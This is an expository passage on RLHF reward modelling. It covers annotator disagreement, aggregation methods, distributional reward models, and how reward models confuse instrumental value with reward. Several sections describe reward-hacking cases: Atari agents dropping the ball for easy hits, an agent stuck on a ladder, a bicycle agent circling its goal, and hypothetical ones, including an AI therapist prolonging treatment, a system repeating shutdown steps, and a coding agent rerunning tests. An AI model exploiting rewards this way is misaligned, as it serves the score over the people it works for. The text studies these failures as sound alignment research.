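Developers often write principles to guide such choices. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) measured how often a list of principles settles which response is better. They used pairs of responses from two safety datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF. For each pair, GPT-4o judged which response, if any, was favored by each of 21 principles from Collective Constitutional AI.

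The principles conflicted on roughly 15–20% of pairs. On the rest, either at least one principle favored a response and none favored the other, or no principle favored either. Annotators have to use their own judgment when principles conflict or when none applies. Suppose a user feels tired and has trouble concentrating. Annotators may all accept that a chatbot should be accurate, refer people to experts and reduce anxiety, but still disagree about whether it should mention the possibility of a brain tumor, depending on which principle they put first.

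Buyl and colleagues estimated these priorities from the pairs where principles conflicted, using the same logistic rule as the Bradley-Terry model. In HH-RLHF, annotators' choices gave high priority to rejecting cruelty and conspiracy theories and low priority to being helpful and protecting free speech, but no principle prevailed in every conflict.

Human labels also went against the principles' consensus on 28.9% of the relevant pairs in HH-RLHF and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call such labels arbitrary, which is too strong. Nobody had asked these annotators to follow the 21 principles, and a consensus can rest on one principle while the other 20 favor neither response. Some of these conflicts may also come from mistakes in GPT-4o's judgments, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 went against the consensus on about 7% to 16% of pairs when they chose between the same responses.

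A longer list of principles wouldn't remove the annotator's discretion. Buyl and colleagues point out that adding principles leaves fewer pairs where none applies but creates more conflicts between principles. More specific principles conflict less often, but they also apply to fewer pairs.

### Whether clearer instructions raise agreement

There is little direct evidence that clearer instructions help. The most encouraging result comes from *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024), in which five researchers classified preferences from HH-RLHF by the value they expressed, such as justice or information seeking. After several rounds of discussion and practice with a shared codebook, they reached an alpha of 0.85 on 200 examples. But deciding which value a text expresses is a different task from deciding which response is better, and the researchers report no score from before the discussions.

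Annotators can still disagree a lot when they have a detailed rubric. For *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), 15 Korean speakers scored responses from 1 to 5. They had a rubric, a model answer worth 5 points and half an hour of training. Two annotators gave the same score 52.2% of the time, differed by one point 30.7% of the time and differed by more than one point 17.1% of the time. If annotators used all five scores equally often, this rate of exact agreement would give a kappa of about 0.40.

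Instructions may also change what annotators pay attention to. Wang and colleagues told annotators to focus on substance, and only 5.9% of the annotators' written reasons mentioned stylistic factors, not counting verbosity and complexity, which were tallied separately. The researchers attribute this to their guidance, but they had no comparison group with different instructions. The guidance may also have discouraged annotators from mentioning style even when it influenced them.

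None of these projects ran the inexpensive experiment of randomly assigning similar annotators to vague or detailed instructions and comparing their agreement. Even if detailed instructions produced higher agreement, they might do so by replacing the original question. If a developer tells annotators to prefer shorter answers, they will agree about the necklace because they are applying that rule, even though their own tastes haven't changed. That suits a developer who wants annotators to extend the company's judgment, in Coyne's terms, but it ruins a survey of what users like.

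### What 73% agreement says about accuracy

Where Condorcet's jury theorem applies, with one right answer and independent mistakes, a developer can estimate annotators' accuracy from how often they agree. If each annotator is right with probability p, two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73

The solution is p ≈ 0.84. A majority of three is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

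p³ + 3p²(1 − p) ≈ 0.93

A majority of five would be right about 97% of the time. On these assumptions, InstructGPT's annotators were individually quite accurate, and three labels per pair would have removed more than half of their errors.

The equation has a second solution, p ≈ 0.16. Annotators who are right 16% of the time agree with each other as often as annotators who are right 84% of the time, so the calculation has to assume that people are usually right. It also fails if they are usually right but tend to misjudge the same pairs. Suppose the worse response sounds more convincing on one pair in five, and each annotator has a 16% chance of judging such a pair correctly and an 84% chance on any other pair. Two annotators still agree 73% of the time, but a majority of three is right on about 76% of pairs. Adding more annotators cannot raise this above 80%.

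Differences in values can produce the same agreement rates as random mistakes. If 84% of people firmly prefer response A and 16% firmly prefer B, two randomly chosen annotators agree 73% of the time, and a majority of three picks A 93% of the time. But nobody has made an error, and the majority vote only identifies the more popular response. A developer could tell the two cases apart by asking the same people again. If they made random mistakes, different people will dissent the second time, whereas people with different values will repeat their answers.

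### Weighting annotators by reliability

A simple majority treats a careful annotator and a careless one alike. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method in 1979 that estimates each person's reliability without an answer key. It works in these steps:

1. Guess the true label of each item, usually by majority vote.
2. Compare each annotator's labels with those guesses to estimate how often the annotator records each label when a given label is true.
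3. Guess the true labels again, giving more weight to annotators who now look reliable.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

In step 3, the probability that A is the true label is proportional to

P(A is true) × the product, over annotators, of P(this annotator's label if A is true)

Suppose one annotator is right 90% of the time and says A, while two others are right 60% of the time and say B. If A and B are equally likely beforehand, the weight for A is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 and the weight for B is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. A is therefore 80% likely to be right, even though two of the three annotators chose B.

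Dawid and Skene's method is useful for a question such as a child's safe dose, but it can penalize a minority view because it assumes that every item has one true label. If most annotators share one view of when a chatbot should discuss religion, and a minority disagrees with them on a quarter of all prompts, the method will probably rate the majority as almost perfectly reliable, say 98%, and the minority as 75% reliable. If two minority annotators and one majority annotator then label a disputed prompt, the minority would win a simple vote, but the method would favor the majority annotator's label, giving it about an 84% chance of being right.

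Before discarding labels from annotators with low reliability scores, a developer can check whether those annotators disagree with the majority on the same prompts and agree with each other. If they do, they probably share a view or a misunderstanding of the instructions, since careless annotators usually make unrelated mistakes.

### One score for a divided population

Developers usually use the combined labels to train one reward model for everybody. Zhang and colleagues found that such a model can score two responses almost as far apart when annotators strongly disagree about them as when they agree. For a model trained on combined HelpSteer2 ratings, the average gap between the two scores was 1.57 points when annotators agreed, 1.34 when they strongly preferred opposite responses, and 0.86 when most of them considered the responses tied.

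Majority voting is part of the reason reward models don't capture disagreement between annotators, since it gives a three-to-one vote the same label as a unanimous one. Zhang and colleagues found that training on every individual label didn't solve the problem. Even a perfectly fitted Bradley-Terry model gives the same scores whether everyone slightly favors A or three-quarters of people firmly want A and a quarter firmly want B.

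*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies how reward models rank responses when annotators disagree because of "hidden context", meaning anything that affects labels but that the reward model doesn't see, such as who the annotator was. It proves that Bradley-Terry training then ranks responses by their Borda count, which here is the average share of annotators who prefer a response to an alternative.

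The Borda winner can lose a direct vote against another answer. Suppose annotators rank three answers to the woman whose father keeps falling. A recommends a care home, B sets out both options, and C recommends that he stay in his house. If 60% of annotators rank them A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A, then B wins the Borda count even though 60% prefer A to B.

| Response | Share preferring it to each alternative | Average |
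|---|---|---|
| A | 60% over B, 60% over C | 60% |
| B | 40% over A, 100% over C | 70% |
| C | 40% over A, 0% over B | 20% |

B gets the highest score, and the reward model predicts that most annotators prefer it to A, although 60% prefer A. B may be a good compromise, because nobody ranks it last. But the result depends on C being in the data. If annotators had compared only A and B, A would have won, so the choice of responses to compare affects whose preference prevails.

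The Borda count also rewards strategic answers. If A's supporters pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win with 60%. A freelancer paid by the hour has little reason to do this, but an organized group might do it if a company had promised to follow the public's votes.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a model that can give any response any score. Real reward models share weights across prompts and see only a few responses to each, so the Borda count only approximates how they score responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that if people's differences act like the same random noise on every response, the scores do rank responses by their average benefit. Differences are unlikely to act this way when a minority has a special stake in one answer. In their example, a college admissions chatbot learns not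 to mention a grant for low-income students because most of its users are too wealthy to need it.

Combining labels based on different meanings of "better" causes similar trouble. Half of HH-RLHF's labels record which response was more helpful, and the other half record which was less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer higher in 3.7% of cases, compared with 25.1% for a model trained on both kinds of label. Annotators who interpret one vague instruction in two ways could have the same effect, and the developer would have no record of which interpretation each annotator used.

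### Who disagrees with whom

Participants in Kirk and colleagues' PRISM study, who came from 75 countries, mostly agreed that a chatbot should be factual, fluent and helpful. On average, they rated the importance of each quality between 86 and 89 out of 100. They disagreed much more about how important it was for a chatbot to reflect their values, which they rated 54 on average, with a standard deviation of 26.

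PRISM participants' rankings of chatbots also varied by region. Participants in Asia ranked one model seven places lower than it ranked overall, and those in Africa ranked another seven places higher. Some of this variation is probably chance, because Kirk and colleagues found that random samples of 100 people also produced quite different rankings of the top ten. Participants also chose their own topics, so people from different regions were partly judging different conversations. People still preferred different answers when the prompts were nearly identical, such as whether God exists, though Ghafouri and colleagues found that some participants were inconsistent in their own preferences.

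*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, a Meta study by Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Every participant saw the same 20 everyday prompts, such as a request for travel recommendations. For each prompt, they chose between a chatbot's default response and three responses written to express different values. Most sets of responses contrasted secular with traditional values, or self-expression with economic and physical security.

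People within each country made very different choices, but the overall pattern was similar across the five countries. The researchers suggest that the countries were similar because the prompts weren't political. If they are right, a separate reward model for each country would make little difference for everyday questions.

Both findings need some qualification. The main analysis excludes every case in which a participant chose the default response. Participants in the United States chose it 61% of the time and those in India 35%, which is itself a considerable difference between countries. By a rough calculation from the survey's design, the exclusion leaves only about three choices for an American's score on each dimension. With so few answers, even random choices would produce widely spread scores, so the survey may exaggerate how much individuals differ.

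The survey also shows how a dataset can hide disagreement, since annotators can't reveal a preference for something they never see. Zhang, Milli and colleagues sampled sets of four ordinary chatbot responses, and on average only 15% of the sets included one that expressed traditional values. Asking a model to write four responses "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%.

Training worked much better with the more varied responses. The researchers had GPT-4o label PRISM's original responses according to a particular value, then trained models on the labels. These models favored that value more than the original model did only about as often as chance would predict. Models trained on the more varied responses did so roughly 70–90% of the time. Meta used this sampling method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons in which at least ten people judged each of 2,582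 prompts.

### Distributions, juries and group models

| Method | What it keeps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One averaged score | the overall ranking | a split population can look like mild agreement |
| A distribution of scores | how much people differ | doesn't say who differs |
| A chosen jury | the verdict of a panel with a known makeup | the panel's minority still loses |
| A model for each group | each group's ranking | less data per model, and differences within groups disappear |

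A distributional reward model predicts an average score μ and a spread σ for each response. In the version by Siththaranjan and colleagues:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, used in place of the logistic function. A developer can then avoid divisive responses by ranking all responses by a low percentile of their score distributions. For example, a response with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5 has a 1st-percentile score of about −1.5. One with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3 has a 1st-percentile score of about 0.3, so it ranks higher. Siththaranjan and colleagues used this rule with a related model and cut the jailbreak rate from 25.1% with the ordinary model to 13.4%. Accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

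These models are much less reliable at recognizing individual divided pairs. Zhang and colleagues measured the chance that a model would rate a randomly chosen divided pair as more divisive than one on which annotators agreed. Ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. The best distributional model scored 0.65, so it still ranked the two pairs wrongly about a third of the time. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) continues this work on four datasets with several labels per pair, using the share of annotators who chose each response as a training signal.

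With a jury, the developer decides whose judgments count and in what proportion, then follows the panel's verdict. The panel can consist of real annotators or a model's predictions of how different annotators would vote. This makes the weighting of groups explicit, but the result depends on the panel's makeup and size. Kirk and colleagues simulated panels that each chose one chatbot for everyone. Smaller panels more often chose one that the wider population liked less. Panels of 100 white Americans chose well for the US population as a whole but left non-white participants worse off. Even the most popular chatbot would be the favorite only 45% of the time when shown with three others chosen at random, so any panel's choice would disappoint many people.

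Separate models for each group help when people disagree more between groups than within them. Suppose 55% of one group and 45% of another group of the same size prefer response A. Giving each group its favorite satisfies 55% of people, compared with 50% if everyone gets A. If the shares are 90% and 10%, giving each group its favorite satisfies 90%. Meta's survey suggests that everyday differences between countries are closer to the first case. Grouping people by their past choices might work better than grouping them by nationality, but it requires many labels per person, and PRISM's follow-up after two years found only a marginal benefit from personalized models.

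### One standard or several

A single standard is clearly right for factual questions, such as what dose of a medicine is safe for a child, and it would be hard to defend a chatbot that gave dangerous instructions to whichever group objected least. Kirk and colleagues add that some preferences may not deserve to shape a system, because they harm the person who holds them or conflict with other people's interests. Consistency is also valuable in itself. Buyl and colleagues draw on the legal principle that similar cases should be treated similarly, which is difficult to follow if each group has its own reward model.

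A developer who wants a single standard can choose one other than the majority's. The chatbot might refuse if any annotator thinks a request is unsafe, or ask for clarification when annotators interpret a prompt differently. Training and testing on majority preferences can undermine such policies. Zhang and colleagues used a distributional reward model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model grades the responses. On 21 of them, some responses complied and others refused, and the grader always gave higher ratings to the ones that complied.

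The strongest reason to keep individual labels is that averaging them destroys information. Developers can compute a majority vote from individual labels at any time, but if they store only the vote, they can't later find out whether the dissenters were careless, confused or members of a group that the chatbot serves badly. Because collecting several labels per prompt is expensive, it makes sense to do so mainly where people are likely to differ, and to store each label with an anonymous identifier. Developers can still choose one rule for everyone while knowing which annotators disagree with it.

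## How reward models mistake means for ends

Annotators can agree about every pair of outputs and still mislead a reward model, because a label doesn't record whether they liked an output for itself or for what it would lead to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, whose AI assistant learns her tastes from her choices. Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She would make the same choice whether she enjoys vegetables more or dislikes them and eats them for her health. In the first case, the assistant should cook vegetables more often, but in the second, it should look for a healthier kind of ice cream.

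### Ends, means and Lincoln's pen

A thing has instrumental value if it is worth having because of what it leads to, as vegetables are for someone who eats them for their health. It has intrinsic value if it is worth having as an end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2004) gives the traditional definition of intrinsic value as the value a thing has "in itself" or "for its own sake", as if the two phrases meant the same thing.

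Korsgaard (2012), in the 1983 essay *Two distinctions in goodness*, argues that whether people value a thing as an end or as a means is a separate question from whether its value comes from the thing itself or from its relation to something else. The philosopher Shelly Kagan gives the example of Abraham Lincoln's pen. A museum may value the pen as an end, with no plans to write with it, but the pen is valuable because Lincoln once held it. *A Distinction in Value* (1999) calls value as an end "final value" and reserves "intrinsic" for value that depends only on a thing's internal properties.

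Researchers who work on reward models mostly need the distinction between ends and means. They speak of terminal and instrumental goals, and for their purposes intrinsic value is value as an end, wherever that value comes from.

### Reward and value in a game of chess

In reinforcement learning, a reward function gives each state's worth as an end, and a value function adds the reward expected to follow. Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) use chess as an example where the reward function is easy to write down: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position. Capturing the opponent's queen therefore has a reward of 0. But if the capture raises a player's chance of winning from 50% to 90%, and draws are impossible, the value of the position rises from 0 to 0.8.

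These terms match the philosophical ones only roughly. The value function includes the state's own reward, so the instrumental part is what remains after subtracting that reward. The value function also depends on how play continues, so capturing a queen is worth less to a player who can't use the advantage. Korsgaard's distinction also matters because a reward function can only use what its description of a state includes. If the description leaves out history, Lincoln's pen must get the same score as an otherwise identical old pen.

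### How the future gets into a label

In early work on RLHF, annotators compared trajectory segments, which are short stretches of an agent's behavior. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, popularized what is still the standard choice model for such comparisons:

P(segment 1 preferred to segment 2) = σ(total reward in segment 1 − total reward in segment 2)

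This is the Bradley-Terry model with a segment's total reward, called its partial return, as the score. It assumes that annotators ignore everything that might happen after the segment ends.

A chess player's only goal is to win, so that is what the reward model should learn to reward. Suppose an annotator compares two clips from a game, one of which shows the player capturing a queen. Neither clip reaches the end of the game, so both have a partial return of 0, and a model that assumes annotators choose by partial return predicts an even split. If annotators choose the capture 90% of the time, the reward model can only fit their labels by giving that clip a total reward about 2.2 points higher. It then rewards capturing queens as an end in itself. Marklund and Van Roy (2024) use chess to make this point in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*.

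They also describe a robot on a grid that should reach a treasure quickly, with each step costing 1 point. One clip shows a single step into what looks like a dead end, and the other shows two steps toward the treasure. The single step has the higher partial return (−1 versus −2), although most people would choose the other clip. Someone who believed the robot would leave the grid on one side and reappear on the other, near the treasure, might prefer the single step. The choice therefore depends on what people believe as well as on what they want.

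Some evidence suggests that real annotators judge this way. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) report that in their earlier research, a choice model that takes the future into account fitted a set of human preferences better than partial return did.

### Early signs in video games

Christiano and colleagues tried to stop contractors from judging clips by what might happen later. They told them to pick the clip in which "better things happen" and to "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip". In the racing game Enduro, the contractors still tended to reward any progress toward passing another car. This helped because an agent rarely passes a car by trying random moves. The agent trained on human labels did better than one trained on the game's own score with a similar algorithm.

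The same habit did harm in a follow-up study on nine Atari games, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), which gave contractors the same instruction and clips of about 1.7 seconds. In Pong and Breakout, the annotator cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes gained by dropping the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit. In games that require exploration, the annotator favored clips in which the agent seemed to be heading somewhere promising. Ibarz and colleagues found that this created "reward pits", where the agent got stuck repeating fruitless behavior.

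Marklund and colleagues describe an agent in Montezuma's Revenge that has to climb a ladder to reach a key but stays on the top rung indefinitely. They attribute this to a learned reward for states from which people expect success.

However, the labels used to train this agent's reward model may not have come from people. Ibarz and colleagues saw agents persistently exploit the reward model only when they froze it and trained a new agent without collecting more labels. They froze the reward model from the best of several runs, and they had repeated only the runs with a simulated annotator. That annotator was a program that compared clips by the points scored in them, so its labels didn't account for points scored later.

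If the ladder agent came from one of those runs, the reward model probably mistimed the reward. A clip in which the agent gets the key may also show the end of the climb, and one label covers both. Ibarz and colleagues mention that imprecise timing made some of their reward models easier to exploit.

A similar problem affects a result that Marklund and Van Roy cite as a sign that people anticipate rewards. Christiano and colleagues found that robots trained on a learned reward did slightly better than robots trained on the true one, perhaps because the learned reward also credited behavior that usually comes before success. But the 1,400 labels behind this result were simulated, so it isn't evidence of how people judge. A reward model may therefore credit means even when the annotator counts only ends.

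Fresh labels can correct some of these errors, but they also repeat the annotator's habits. Ibarz and colleagues found that when they kept collecting labels during training, the annotator could mark down an exploit soon after it appeared. The trouble in Pong and Breakout remained, however, even though their human annotators also labeled throughout training, about every six hours.

### A little value mixed into the reward

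Marklund and colleagues, whose paper came out in the proceedings of the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in 2026, define the confusion precisely. A learned reward r̂ conflates the true reward r with the value function V* if

c × r̂ + k = (1 − β) × r + β × V*

for some β above 0 and no higher than 1. Here V* is the value of each state under the best possible policy, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Because the task never ends, V* counts only how far future rewards exceed the long-run average. The constants c (which must be positive) and k allow for rescaling and shifting the scores, which doesn't change which policy is best. The number β is the degree of conflation. At 1, the learned reward is just the value function.

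Their example has three states. An agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. Each time it tries to leave, it has a small chance of reaching an intermediate state, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay or move to the goal, which has a large reward. After the goal, it returns to the common state.

Suppose the goal is worth 20 and the chance of leaving the common state is 1% per step. An agent that always tries to move on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one at the intermediate state and one at the goal. The cycle takes 102 steps and earns 19 points, or about 0.19 per step. Suppose also that the reward model scores every state correctly except the intermediate state, which it scores +1.

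| What the agent does | True reward per step | Learned score per step |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Completes the cycle | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Stops at the intermediate state | −1 | 1 |

An agent trained on the learned score will stop at the intermediate state, which is the worst thing it can do. The goal's score is 20 times as high, but the agent can collect it only about once in 102 steps, and it can collect the intermediate state's score on every step. Any score above about 0.2 for the intermediate state would have the same result.

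If the common state has a value of 0, the intermediate state has a value of 18.6 and the goal 19.8. The intermediate state is nearly as valuable as the goal because it is one step away from it, so mixing in a little value quickly raises the intermediate state's score. A score of +1 for that state corresponds to a β of about 0.10, and a β of 0.06 is enough to make stopping there the best policy.

In general, the threshold for β is roughly the chance of leaving the common state plus the reciprocal of the goal's reward, so it takes less conflation to spoil the result when the final reward is rarer and larger. If the goal were worth 1,000 and the chance of leaving were 0.1%, a β of about 0.002 would be enough.

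### What the three theorems prove

Theorem 1 applies only to this example. For any minimum degree of conflation, however slight, an agent that maximizes the learned reward will earn a true reward of −1 per step if the goal's reward is large enough and the chance of leaving the common state is small enough. But slight conflation isn't always dangerous. With the numbers above, a β of 0.05 does no harm, because completing the cycle still gets the highest learned score.

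Theorem 2 gives one way for conflation to arise. It assumes that annotators judge a clip by the rewards inside it plus the value of the state where it ends (the bootstrapped return), and choose according to the logistic rule. The developer then trains the reward model as if they had used partial return. The theorem also requires that

- each clip shows a single step, and both clips in a pair start from the same state;
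- the comparisons link all the states, directly or through other states;
- there are unlimited labels, and the reward model can give each state any score.

Under these conditions, the reward model learns the value function, up to a constant. Both clips start in the same state, which cancels out of the comparison, so annotators' choices depend only on the value of the state where each clip ends.

In the three-state example, the learned scores would be 0, 18.6 and 19.8. Suppose an annotator compares a clip in which the agent moves from the intermediate state to the goal with one in which it stays put. The annotator correctly prefers the first about 77% of the time. But after training, the agent learns to stay in the intermediate state, because it gets 18.6 points per step for staying and only about 0.38 for completing the cycle.

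Theorem 3 proves that this happens in the example whenever the goal's reward exceeds

(1 + ε + ε²) / (1 − ε²)

where ε is the chance of leaving the common state. With ε at 1%, a reward of 1.02 is enough. The goal needn't be especially valuable here because conflation is complete, with a β of 1.

The last two theorems cover only single-step clips. In longer clips, the rewards from each step add up while the value of the final state still counts once, so the reward model should learn a mixture of the two. Marklund and colleagues expect severe misalignment in this case too, but they don't prove it. They also accept that their definition is probably too strict for real reward models, which are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value.

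### Where the confusion would do most harm

Marklund and colleagues expect the problem in environments where high-reward states are hard to revisit but some states with low reward and high value are easy to revisit. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the agent can complete the level only once but can stand at the top of the ladder indefinitely.

Marklund and colleagues give the hypothetical example of an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists may ask a patient to resist checking a lock for a minute, then for longer and longer. Suppose a reward model learns from choices between therapists' transcripts and rewards each short period of resistance. A cured patient stops coming, so an AI that maximizes its total reward might keep the patient practicing one-minute exercises forever. They admit that a well-meaning provider would notice and fix this, but they think the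 AI might then pursue another intermediate goal.

The same problem can arise when the user's goal is for an AI system to shut down. If the reward model gives some credit for steps toward shutdown, a system that stays on can keep collecting credit by repeating them. This differs from the familiar worry that a system will resist being turned off because it can't achieve its goals while off. The problem arises only if the system can repeat those steps, and in many real shutdown procedures it couldn't.

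### Rewarding progress without rewarding position

Rewarding progress can also be useful, as it was in Enduro. Developers often do it on purpose, a practice called reward shaping, because agents learn faster from frequent small rewards than from rare large ones. One could therefore argue that agents learn better from a reward model that gives credit for means than from one that gives credit only for the end.

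Whether this works depends on how the reward is added. Marklund and colleagues describe a 1998 experiment in which an agent learning to steer a bicycle was rewarded for moving closer to its destination. It learned to ride in circles around the destination, collecting the reward on each approach, because there was no penalty for moving away.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a kind of shaping that avoids this. The developer picks any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and adds a bonus to each step:

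bonus = γ × Φ(new state) − Φ(old state)

Here γ is the discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards and equals 1 when there is no discounting. Adding this bonus never changes which policies are best. Apart from rescaling, no other change to the reward has that guarantee unless the developer knows more about the environment. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known failures of reward shaping to bonuses that don't have this form.

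The guarantee holds because the bonuses cancel when the agent returns to where it started. The value function can serve as the potential, but adding the value function itself has a very different effect. In the three-state example, without discounting:

| Step | Bonus with value as the potential | Bonus from adding value itself |
|---|---|---|
| Common state to intermediate state | +18.6 | +18.6 |
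| Intermediate state to goal | +1.2 | +19.8 |
| Goal to common state | −19.8 | 0 |
| Staying at the intermediate state | 0 | +18.6 |

With the potential-based bonus, the full cycle adds up to 0, and an agent that stays at the intermediate state still loses 1 point per step. If the developer adds the value function directly, the same agent gains 17.6 points per step. The potential-based bonus rewards an agent for moving to a better state and subtracts the same amount when it goes back, but a reward model that gives the intermediate state a high score rewards the agent for being there.

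### When annotators judge the decision

Knox and colleagues show that annotators' foresight can be much less harmful. They assume that annotators judge how good each decision was, given where the agent started. The optimal advantage measures this by comparing an action, including its consequences, with the best action available in the same state. It is 0 for the best action and negative for any worse one.

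If a developer trains on such choices with the partial return model, the reward model learns advantages, and the developer mistakes them for rewards. Knox and colleagues prove that this mistake does no harm if the reward model learns the advantages exactly. The best action in each state earns 0 and no action earns more, so the agent maximizes its return by taking the best action every time. In the three-state example, staying at the intermediate state has an advantage of −1.19 and moving on has one of 0, so the agent does best by moving on.

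This doesn't contradict Theorem 2, because the two reward models score different things. Annotators look ahead in both cases, and the two kinds of annotator would even make the same choices between clips that start from the same state, as long as chance plays no part in what happens. In Theorem 2, the reward model gives each state a single score, so it can't distinguish arriving at the intermediate state from lingering there. Knox and colleagues' version scores an action in a given state, so it can reward the arrival and penalize the lingering. The Atari reward models of Ibarz and colleagues took only the screen as input, because including the agent's action hadn't improved performance.

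A real reward model only approximates the advantages, which brings back some of the danger. Labels don't determine the overall level of the scores, so the best action in a state may score somewhat above or below 0. If the scores around some loop add up to more than 0, an agent can repeat it forever and never finish its task. If every loop adds up to less than 0, the agent will end the task even when it should continue.

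Knox and colleagues tested this in 90 small grid worlds with simulated preferences. They compared agents that used the learned advantages as rewards with agents that took the action with the highest advantage. The results differed in only 75 of 1,080 runs, and in 73 of those the loops predicted which agent would do better. Training on clips that continued past the end of the task, with a reward of 0 for the extra time, moved the scores closer to the correct level but not all the way to it.

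Agents also learned faster from the learned advantages than from the true reward, which supports the argument for rewarding progress. Even so, Knox and colleagues warn against relying on the partial return model, because it often makes an agent arbitrarily seek or avoid the end of its task.

### Single responses and long tasks

Chatbot training seems to escape the problem because the system has no chance to linger. A system like InstructGPT writes a response and gets one score for it, and training then treats the task as finished. The system produces its text piece by piece, but the reward model scores it only at the end. Knox and colleagues describe this as setting the discount factor to 0, so that later turns of the conversation don't count.

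A system trained on one response at a time can't plan ahead, so it helps if annotators take the future into account in their scores. Imagine an agent in the three-state example that looks only at the score of the next state. If the scores are values, it leaves the common state (18.6 is higher than 0) and then moves on to the goal (19.8 is higher than 18.6), as intended. It never tries to leave if the scores are true rewards, because moving to the next state loses 1 point.

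For example, a chatbot might answer the woman who is worried about her father by asking what usually happens just before he falls. The question itself does little for her, but her reply could help the chatbot give her much better advice next. An annotator who prefers the question for that reason gives a useful label.

Knox and colleagues offer a similar interpretation of how developers trained ChatGPT and other chatbots. If annotators' choices reflect advantages, it is right to pick the response with the highest score, and the discount factor no longer matters. They point out that without this interpretation, treating each turn of a long conversation as a separate task is an "unexplained decision".

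The same label becomes risky if the developer adds up scores over a whole conversation. The chatbot could then score higher by asking questions for twenty turns than by giving good advice that ends the conversation. This meets both of Marklund and colleagues' conditions, since the advice is hard to repeat and the questions are easy to repeat.

Agents that work through many steps are more exposed to this problem. Suppose annotators like to see a coding agent run tests, because testing usually leads to a working program. If a reward model scores every step and the developer trains the agent on the total, the agent can keep raising its total by rerunning the same tests, but only until it finishes the program. Limiting the number of steps would reduce the waste without removing the incentive. Scoring only the finished program would remove it, but the agent would lose the frequent feedback that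 makes learning faster.

This remains a prediction for language-model agents. The theorems about severe misalignment cover one environment with three states, and Knox and colleagues' experiments used small grids and simulated annotators. The clearest harm from real annotators' labels is in Pong and Breakout, but Ibarz and colleagues had only one run with human labels for each game. A direct test would use the same human labels to train two copies of a language-model agent, one on the total of its step scores and the other on each step's score separately. If only the first copy started repeating intermediate steps, conflation would be the likely cause.

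## Ways to separate means from ends

Developers can try to separate means from ends in the labels, using a choice model that allows for foresight. Or they can change what annotators do by training them, rewording the question or asking them directly what they care about.

### Judging a clip by its regret

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) propose that annotators judge how far the behavior in a clip falls short of the best possible behavior. They call this shortfall regret. When nothing in the task depends on chance,

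regret = V*(start) − (total reward in the clip + V*(end))

P(clip 1 preferred to clip 2) = σ(regret of clip 2 − regret of clip 1)

V* is the value of a state under the best possible policy. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal five steps away. In one clip it takes two steps toward the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the partial return model from the last section predicts an even split. But the first clip has a regret of 0, because both steps were the best available. In the second, the robot has lost 2 points and is seven steps from the goal, so it will lose at least 9 points in total instead of 5. Its regret is 4, and the regret model predicts that 98% of choices will favor the first clip.

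If chance plays a part, the model adds up the regret of each decision:

regret = sum over steps of (V*(state) − Q*(state, action))

Q* is the expected total reward from taking an action and then behaving perfectly. This version of regret doesn't depend on luck, so buying a lottery ticket has the same positive regret whether or not the ticket wins.

Knox and colleagues prove that the regret model is identifiable. If annotators choose this way and label every possible pair of clips many times, their labels contain enough information to find a reward function with the same best policies as their own. The proof works because only the best behavior has a regret of 0, so the clips that nothing beats show which actions are best in each state.

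The partial return model has no such guarantee. Suppose an agent can play safe for 0 points or take a bet with an even chance of winning 11 points or losing 10. An annotator who perfectly follows partial return prefers a clip of the agent winning to one of it playing safe, and the safe clip to one of it losing. They would give the same labels if the prize were 9 points, although the bet would then be a mistake. An annotator who follows regret would prefer both betting clips to the safe clip when the prize is 11, and the safe clip to both when it is 9.

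Partial return also can't determine the overall level of the rewards when all the clips are the same length. As the last section explained, leaving that level undetermined can make an agent avoid finishing its task.

### A delivery van and 1,812 preferences

These proofs assume that annotators follow the model, so Knox and colleagues tested whether people do. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them a game in which a van crosses a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earns 50 points, hitting a sheep loses 50, and most moves lose 1 or 2. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

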